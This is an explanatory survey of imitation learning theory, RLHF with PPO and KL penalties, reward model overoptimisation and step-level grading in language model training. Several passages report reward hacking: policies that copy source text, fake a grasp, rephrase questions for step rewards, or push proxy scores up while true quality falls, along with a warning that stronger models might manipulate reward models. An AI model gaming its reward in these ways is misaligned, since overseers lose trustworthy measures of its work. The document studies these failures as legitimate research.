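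Another way to train without an expert is to replace the target words with a score. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) introduced MIXER, which combines ordinary next-word training with REINFORCE. The reward comes from comparing the finished sequence with the reference, so it doesn't depend on treating the reference's next word as the right continuation of a different beginning.

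Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, went further in 2023 and argued that the chance of a response staying acceptable shrinks exponentially with its length. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the response outside the set of acceptable answers, a response of $T$ tokens stays inside with probability $(1-e)^T$. For $e = 0.001$, that is 37% at 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 at 10,000. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, cite him among those who have speculated that compounding error is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

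Like the last column of the table above, the calculation assumes that $e$ stays the same however long the task is and that the model never recovers from a mistake. But a model that cannot take back a token may still correct itself in later ones.

### When length does not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this second assumption can be badly wrong. They studied behaviour cloning with the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expert's action. This is also the usual loss for training language models. They mainly assumed that the model can represent the expert exactly for some setting of its parameters, and that the total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and some fixed $R$, however long the rollout is.

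For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, with $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, they proved that the expected reward $J$ of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The horizon does not appear. The standard earlier analysis had an extra factor of $T$ on the right, and if the reward could be as large as $T$, this gave the familiar $T^2$.

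The factor disappears because two effects cancel. Longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong, but their demonstrations also contain more evidence against a policy that goes wrong. For example, a flawed policy might give the expert's action a probability of 0.999 at every step, where the correct policy gives it a probability of 1. A demonstration of 1,000 steps then has probability 0.37 under the flawed policy and 1 under the correct one. Ten such demonstrations are together about 22,000 times less likely under the flawed policy, so training will reject it. If each demonstration has 10,000 steps, a single one is enough.

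This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the error rate as given, while Foster and colleagues ask what error rate a given number of demonstrations leads to. The cancellation requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If each step has its own parameters, a longer demonstration provides no more data about any one of them, and the factor of $T$ returns.

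The result applies to the ordinary case of one reward between 0 and 1 per response. If rewards arrive at every step and can add up to $T$, the loss grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for DAgger on recoverable tasks. Foster and colleagues also proved that questioning the expert during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the candidate policies. Experts that act partly at random are harder to copy, and the loss can then grow with $T^2$ when rewards arrive at every step, unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to the one used for DAgger.

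They tested the prediction on tasks whose length they could change. They used reinforcement learning to train one expert to control a simulated walking robot and another to play the Atari game BeamRider, then trained imitators on the experts' rollouts with the log loss. With rewards scaled to be comparable across lengths, the gap between imitator and expert did not depend on task length for the robot and shrank slightly as tasks got longer in BeamRider. In simplified tests on text generation, performance was largely independent of length, although they describe those results as more nuanced.

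This is good evidence that long rollouts alone need not ruin a copy. But the experts in the two control tasks were themselves trained policies, which an imitator can plausibly represent quite well, and the same may not be true of a human driver.

### When the model cannot match the expert

In practice the expert often lies outside what the model can represent. A language model of limited size trains on text from the whole internet, and developers train small models on the output of much larger ones. Rohatgi and colleagues asked what happens then. They measured the distance $D$ between two models' distributions over whole responses (the Hellinger distance), which limits how much the two can differ in average reward. They looked for guarantees of the form

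$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \;\le\; K \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^*) + (\text{an error that vanishes with more data}).$$

The minimum is the error of the best model available, and $K$ is the factor by which training multiplies that error. With the log loss, $K$ grows at least in proportion to $T$, even in well-behaved examples. Suppose the best available model has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert. Leaving out constants, training could produce a model at a distance of 0.1 for responses of 1,000 tokens and 1, a very poor match, for 10,000 tokens. In the worst case $K$ is infinite, because if the best model gives probability zero to a token in even one demonstration, its loss is infinite and training won't select it, however good it is otherwise.

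Rohatgi and colleagues improved the log loss so that $K$ is roughly proportional to $T$ even in the bad cases, and proved that no loss that adds up a term for each token can do better. The demonstrations contain enough information to keep $K$ constant, but the known method for extracting it takes far too much computation to be practical. They also showed that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant $K$ for a simplified class of language models.

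### What is left of the case for the learner's own states

Plain imitation can work at any length when the model can represent its expert and the total reward is bounded, so LeCun's formula is not a general law about text generators. The case for training a model on the states it reaches itself is strongest when it cannot copy the expert everywhere. Such a model will inevitably make errors, so where it makes them and what it does next matter a great deal.

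DAgger's most successful experiments were of this kind. A linear controller working from a tiny image can't reproduce a human's steering. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the screen. These learners were bound to reach states the expert avoided, and they could recover once they had advice for those states. Foster and colleagues think that online imitation probably has real benefits in practice, and that the assumptions in current theory are too coarse to explain them.

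Training on the learner's states doesn't solve every problem, though. The limit that Rohatgi and colleagues proved for losses summed over tokens also covers the losses used in online imitation. It doesn't cover a reward for the whole response, because that isn't a token-by-token loss. This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning would do better, and reinforcement learning has the added problem of finding a reward.

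*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes this problem for methods that first learn a reward from the demonstrations and then use reinforcement learning to maximise it. In the worst case, the learner may have to try every path to find the one that earns the reward. Efficient versions therefore start the learner's rollouts from states in the expert's demonstrations instead of always at the beginning. For the model that writes "6" once in a million attempts, this would mean starting some rollouts with the "6" already written.

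## Language models trained on human preferences, and the first measurements of overoptimisation, 2017 to 2024

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout. An answer key can provide one for arithmetic, but no simple program can judge a summary, and a training run may use a million rollouts or more, too many for people to read. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues addressed this problem in fairly simple simulated environments. People judged some of the rollouts, and a second model learned to predict their judgements and scored the rest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

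### A reward learned from comparisons

People find it hard to give consistent marks on a scale, so labellers usually pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. The *reward model* is a language model with an extra output that gives a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a complete answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs on choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. They assumed that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference in score:

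$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} .$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If one output scores 1 point higher than another, its predicted chance of being preferred is 73%. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

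### Several updates from one batch

Both teams trained their policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which John Schulman and colleagues had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Instead of discarding its rollouts after one update, PPO makes several updates from each batch, and both teams went through every batch four times. After the first update the rollouts are slightly off-policy, and PPO corrects for this with the *importance ratio*

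$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

If the old policy began the sum 5 + 2 × 3 with "6" in 60% of rollouts and the current one does so in 66%, the ratio for "6" is 1.1. Each old rollout that begins with "6" then counts as 1.1 rollouts. This corrects how often the token occurs in a given state, but the states themselves still occur as often as they did under the old policy. That error stays small only while the two policies are close, so PPO also removes the incentive to move far. With $\hat A_t$ for the estimated advantage, it maximises the average over tokens of

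$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose "6" has an advantage of +0.4. The objective rises as the policy makes "6" more probable, until the ratio reaches 1.2 and the probability reaches 72%. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so this token contributes nothing to the gradient.

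The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If other updates have lowered the probability of "6" to 42%, its ratio is 0.7, and the unclipped term (0.28) is smaller than the clipped one (0.32). The minimum selects the unclipped term, which still has a slope, so training can correct the mistake. A token's ratio can still leave the clipping range, because a language model's tokens share parameters and an update for one token can change the probability of another. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clipping approximates an older method, which constrains each policy change explicitly but requires more computation.

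### An advantage for every token

The advantages come from a learned value function, or critic. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the critic trains alongside the policy to reduce the squared error of its predictions. PPO turns those predictions into advantages by *generalised advantage estimation*, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $V$ for the critic's prediction,

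$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

where $V$ is zero after the end of the response. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and both teams set it to 1. Each $\delta_t$ is a change in prediction of the kind that Sutton used in temporal-difference learning, and $\lambda$ again controls how far later changes reach back.

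For the failed rollout "7", "21", end, a perfect critic assigns all the blame to "7", whatever the value of $\lambda$. An imperfect critic might correctly predict 0.6 at the start but respond late to the mistake, predicting 0.5 after "7" and 0 after "21".

| $\lambda$ | Advantage of "7" | Advantage of "21" | Advantage of the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.575 | −0.50 | 0 |
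| 1 | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the critic's mistake shifts most of the blame to the wrong token. At $\lambda = 1$ the first token gets its full share, because its advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at the start, but that advantage also includes all the random variation from later tokens. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95. Their summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so a prediction error at the last token of the longest summaries still counted toward the first token's advantage at 9% of its size. Over 10,000 tokens it would contribute effectively nothing, and the credit given to early tokens would depend entirely on the critic's predictions changing soon after those tokens.

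### One score at the end and a penalty at every token

Ziegler and colleagues did not train on the reward model's score alone. They subtracted a penalty for straying from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence* between the two models, measured in nats. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the starting model.

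The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the penalty splits into one term per token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

These rewards go into the advantage formula. Suppose each token of a 40-token summary is 1.5 times as probable as under the starting model. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty subtracts 0.02 per token, or 0.81 over the whole summary. If the reward model scores the summary at 1.5, the total reward is 0.69. The model being trained therefore receives a penalty at every token, but still receives the reward based on human preferences only once per summary.

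Clipping keeps the policy close to the version that produced the latest batch, while the penalty keeps it close to the model that training started from, however many batches have passed.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the answers varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text for which the reward model is valid. On their style tasks, they also needed it to keep the text coherent, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive. Without the penalty, a model trained for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

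The penalty doesn't rule anything out, though. The policy that maximises the combined reward has the form

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

At $\beta = 0.05$, if two answers are equally probable at the start and one scores 1 point higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 485 million times as often. In practice, training stops before the policy reaches this optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues' policy was still well short of it after 2 million rollouts.

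The method worked well on short texts. Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to a broad class of written instructions. It introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that kept the same architecture but followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3.

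PPO with a KL penalty also took a lot of computation, because it needs the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate critic as large as the policy, because sharing parameters between the two gave clearly worse results. Their 6.7-billion-parameter run took about 320 GPU-days.

### Training that follows a wrong score

A bug reversed the sign of the reward in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while it was trained towards the lowest ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt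 a run, as Toyota workers can halt a production line.

A common problem is a reward that is right most of the time but not always. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But the models mostly copied, and on news articles 98% of their sentences came straight from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers hadn't told the labellers to penalise it. Some labellers also seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model therefore learned to favour copying, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

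(Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in 2017, when a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.)

Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their labellers, then tested how far they could optimise against the reward model. They trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preference. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats, which for a 48-token summary is over 5 nats per token. At that level, a typical token is about 180 times as probable as it was under the initial policy.

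Direct tests of the reward models revealed some of the errors that such a policy could exploit. Labellers made small edits that improved existing summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even if the post only told an embarrassing story. This error may have arisen because most of the training posts were about relationships, where people do ask for advice.

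### Why the scores stop working

The reward model learns from a particular collection of answers, and training then changes which answers the policy produces. The reward model must now score answers unlike those it learned from, just as the cloned driver had to steer in situations unlike those in its training data. It isn't trained on the new answers unless somebody labels them.

Stiennon and colleagues' agreement figures are consistent with this, although they are weaker evidence than they look. Their larger reward model agreed with labellers on about 70% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, and on 62% when both summaries came from the policy trained with reinforcement learning. The labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 70% to 60%. Two good summaries are harder to tell apart, so part of the reward model's drop comes from the harder comparisons.

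Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separated two effects that are easy to confuse. One is present even if the answers never leave familiar ground. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise. An answer chosen for its high score will tend to have lucky noise as well as good quality. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is

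$$\hat x \cdot \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}} .$$

With equal variances, only half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. But true quality still rises whenever the score does, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline in quality.

The decline happens only when the reward model has learned a relationship that holds in its training data but not outside it. For example, longer answers may always be better among ordinary answers, so a reward model could learn that length is good. The policy then lengthens its answers until extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues thought that failures of this type were the main cause of the falling part of their curves.

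### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Measuring the whole curve with human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of people. This model, taken from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy model and scored the results with the gold model. Later work, including *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), also uses a gold model in place of human labellers.

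They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs. The other, *best-of-n*, involves no training: the original model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original model is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and a gold score of zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

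$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the true score improves early on, and $b$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors build up.

To find the peak for best-of-n, we set the derivative $a - 2bd$ to zero. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $a - b\log d - b$. This gives

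| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak, $d^*$ | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $2d^*$ | $e\,d^* \approx 2.72\,d^*$ |

For reinforcement learning, if $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$ (invented values, with the score in standard deviations of the gold model), the peak is at $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.39$.

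| KL divergence in nats | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 1.14 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 625 | 25 | −1.09 |

The first 9 nats bring more than three-quarters of the possible gain. The proxy score would keep rising throughout the table, roughly in proportion to $d$, so someone watching only the proxy would see no reason to stop at 54.6 nats.

Best-of-n is safer in practice because it needs so many samples to overoptimise. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.16$, the gain peaks at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. PPO has no such limit, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

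Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Their formula for reinforcement learning is more of a convenient fit, and they noted that it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so they declined later and more slowly. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy and did not overoptimise it more, although this comparison involved only two policy sizes.

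Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much like stopping early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty can prevent overoptimisation only by giving up further training, and someone still has to choose its strength.

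These results apply to human preferences only to the extent that the gold model is a good stand-in for people. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. This is the kind of overoptimisation the experiment was designed to capture. But among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, even though a sponge is the riddle's usual answer. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people's judgements, or those judgements from what people really want. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate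 a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### New labels for new answers

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 with direct preference optimisation and its relatives, which train the policy directly on fixed comparisons. With or without a reward model, a fixed set of comparisons covers only some of the answers a policy may come to give.

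The obvious remedy is to label the answers that the policy produces now, as DAgger does with the states a learner visits. Ziegler and colleagues did this by collecting labels throughout training and retraining the reward model 19 times. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 64% of the time (71% according to the paper's introduction) over one trained with the same number of labels on the original model's answers. On the simpler style tasks, collecting labels throughout training made no difference.

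Because labelling was continuous, the reward model might already have trained on a poor labeller's work by the time quality checks identified that person. The researchers blamed this setup for their failure to catch the copying. They recommended working in batches, collecting labels, retraining the reward model and training the policy against it before sampling again. Stiennon and colleagues adopted large batches, and their labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

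Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what repeated labelling could achieve. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, with a fresh reward model each time. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

The extra term is $b\,d\log k$. Setting the derivative to zero again shows that the distance to the peak and the score at the peak each grow by a factor of $k$. In the example above, four rounds would raise the best score from 1.48 to 5.9 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. New labels also do not reduce the share of each gain that is only noise.

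### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ random answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ better than average. Selecting it shifts the distribution of answers by about $\log n$ nats. So even with perfect judgement, a shift of $K$ nats can raise average quality by no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

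The labels impose a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and say nothing about any others, so the gain can't exceed that of picking the best of $2M$. Up to constants, and ignoring the fact that only some answers suit a given prompt,

$$\text{gain} \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \log M)} .$$

Once $K$ passes $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more true improvement and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

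They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score under best-of-n, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but the exact form is less certain.

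Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted answers from the original model instead of training a policy, which uses KL divergence far more efficiently than PPO does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed many more nats than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimise, so $\log M$ cannot be used directly as the KL limit for a PPO run. Another approach is to make the reward more conservative, for example by combining several reward models or lowering uncertain scores. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which this reduced the damage. According to the title of one of these studies, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

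## Grading each step of a solution, 2022 to 2025

A reader can check a written solution to a mathematics problem one step at a time. Scoring each step could help training in two ways. If a model works out 5 + 2 × 3 by adding first, step scores could mark "7" as wrong without penalizing "21", so training would need fewer rollouts to find the mistake. Step scores could also catch solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which get full marks when only the final answer is checked.

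*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a solution with a correct answer but a faulty step. In the problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly gave 12, but one of its steps was "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

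### Two experiments with human graders

Uesato and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Annotators compared the model's solutions with a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

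A *process reward model*, or step grader, learned to predict these labels. An *outcome reward model*, or outcome grader, learned from the answer key alone, which gave every step of a solution the same label based on whether the final answer was right. For reinforcement learning, the policy generated 96 solutions to each problem, the outcome grader picked one, and the policy trained on it as if it were a human example. With the step grader, the policy generated 96 candidates for the next step and continued from the one the grader scored highest.

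| Training | Grader that helps choose the final answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Step | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against the outcome grader | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training against the step grader | Step | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| No written solutions beyond five in the prompt, then training on final answers | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |

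The last column is imprecise because it is based on 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. Still, the model trained directly on final answers clearly reasoned worse than the others, and the two graders gave nearly the same results.

The outcome grader had largely learned to grade steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer, and warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. The two graders may also have been similar partly because the step grader started from the outcome grader's parameters, since there were so few step labels.

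In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found a clearer benefit from step grading on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Human graders labelled steps in GPT-4's solutions as good, neutral or bad, producing a dataset called PRM800K. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome grading at about 8%. The benefit may have been less clear on GSM8K because its problems need fewer steps, which leaves less for a step grader to add.

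Lightman and colleagues used their step grader to select among finished solutions, not to train the policy with reinforcement learning. Their result therefore shows that step grades help to pick good solutions, but leaves open whether the grades would stay reliable if a policy were trained against them.

### Labels from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, especially for hard mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model that wrote several continuations of a solution from a given step, and compared each final answer with the answer key. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

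The soft label estimates the value of the state after the step, for the model that writes the continuations. PPO's critic learns to predict the same kind of quantity.

Wang and colleagues trained their grader on the hard labels, mainly for convenience. With four continuations by a strong model, the labels agreed with human judgement on 86% of 160 test steps, but agreement fell as the number of continuations rose. This is expected, because a single successful continuation is enough to label a step good. If each continuation from a bad step has a 10% chance of recovering, the step is wrongly labelled good 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight.

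They then trained policies with PPO, giving a reward at the end of each step. This raised the MATH score of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with a single reward from an outcome grader raised it to 31.3%, so rewarding each step added 1.7 points.

The grader also became less useful once PPO had trained the policy. Before PPO, it beat a majority vote at choosing among 256 solutions to each problem in a MATH test set (37.3% against 35.1%). On solutions from the trained policy, it did worse than the vote (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues thought the original grader was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. They also found that a grader trained on PRM800K did worse on their models' solutions than one trained on their own labels, partly because PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions. Both results suggest that a step grader is most reliable on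 the kind of solutions it was trained on.

Unlike human labels, continuation labels also reflect any flaw in the answer key, because they measure whether a step tends to lead to a reward. If the key accepts a list of every number up to twenty, the first line of such a list gets a high label, while a human would probably mark it as nonsense.

### What one step earns

Suppose 6 of 10 continuations succeed from the text before a step and 2 of 10 succeed from the text after it. The change in value across the step estimates its advantage:

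$$\hat A = \frac{2}{10} - \frac{6}{10} = -0.4, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{10}} = 0.2 .$$

The step looks harmful, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from about −0.8 to zero. Cutting the error to 0.05 would take 160 continuations from each point.

The step's reward could also be the value itself, but this rewards padding. If the model restates the question and its chance of success stays at 6 in 10, that useless sentence gets a reward of 0.6, and ten such sentences get 6. Rewarding the change in value instead gives them zero. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded steps by the value a strong model would have after them, and the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

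### Replacing the critic with samples

PPO's critic is supposed to supply these values. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested how well it does so in mathematics. The researchers ran 256 continuations from points in the middle of solutions and treated the success rates as the true values. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so about one time in five, the rate expected by chance.

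The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, though, so by this standard measure it looked well trained. A critic could do that by predicting which problems are easy, without identifying which steps matter. This critic's errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspected that it had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed.

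VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO and drops the critic:

1. The policy writes a solution, and a program divides it into steps.
2. From the beginning of each step, the policy writes nine continuations. Their average reward is the value at that point.
3. The change in value across a step becomes the advantage of every token in it. For the last step, the solution's actual reward takes the place of the value after it.
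4. PPO updates the policy on the original solution only and discards the continuations.

This is practical because a language model's state is text. Feeding the model the text so far returns it to the middle of a solution, whereas it is harder to return a robot to the middle of a movement.

The method still needs a lot of sampling. A ten-step solution needs 90 continuations. If the steps are equally long and the continuations are about as long as the text they replace, that is about as much text as 50 full solutions. The amount of sampling grows with the square of the solution's length, because a longer solution has more steps and longer continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens. A 10,000-token solution with steps of the same size would need about a hundred times as much sampling as a 1,024-token one.

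At the shorter length, each round of training with VinePPO took up to twice as long as with PPO for a model of 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one of 1.1 billion. But the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in a third. VinePPO also beat methods that give every token of a response the same credit. With nine continuations, the error in a single step's estimated effect is often larger than the true effect, since most steps hardly change the chance of success. But these errors, unlike a critic's bias, average out over many solutions.

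### Progress judged by another model

Even exact knowledge of the policy's own advantages would only remove noise from the update, since one reward at the end already gives the right direction on average. Setlur and colleagues wanted step rewards that would also change what the policy learns. They measured progress by the success rate of a different model, the *prover*, and weighted each step in the update by

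$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Each bonus goes only to the step that earned it. If a step also collected the bonuses of all later steps, they would add up to the final reward minus the prover's expectation before the step, which is just the outcome reward with another baseline.

The prover's success rate has to differ between good and bad steps, so the prover can't be so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds. Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover that gets $K$ attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any, so that a success rate of $p$ becomes $1-(1-p)^K$. How well this prover separates good steps from bad ones depends on $K$.

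| Change in the policy's own success rate | Advantage with 1 attempt | With 4 attempts | With 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 6% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| From 20% to 60% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.001 |

More attempts make a small improvement easier to detect on a hard problem, but on an easier one, 32 attempts succeed almost regardless of the step, so the results no longer show whether the step helped. In tests where the grader guided a search for answers, four attempts usually worked best.

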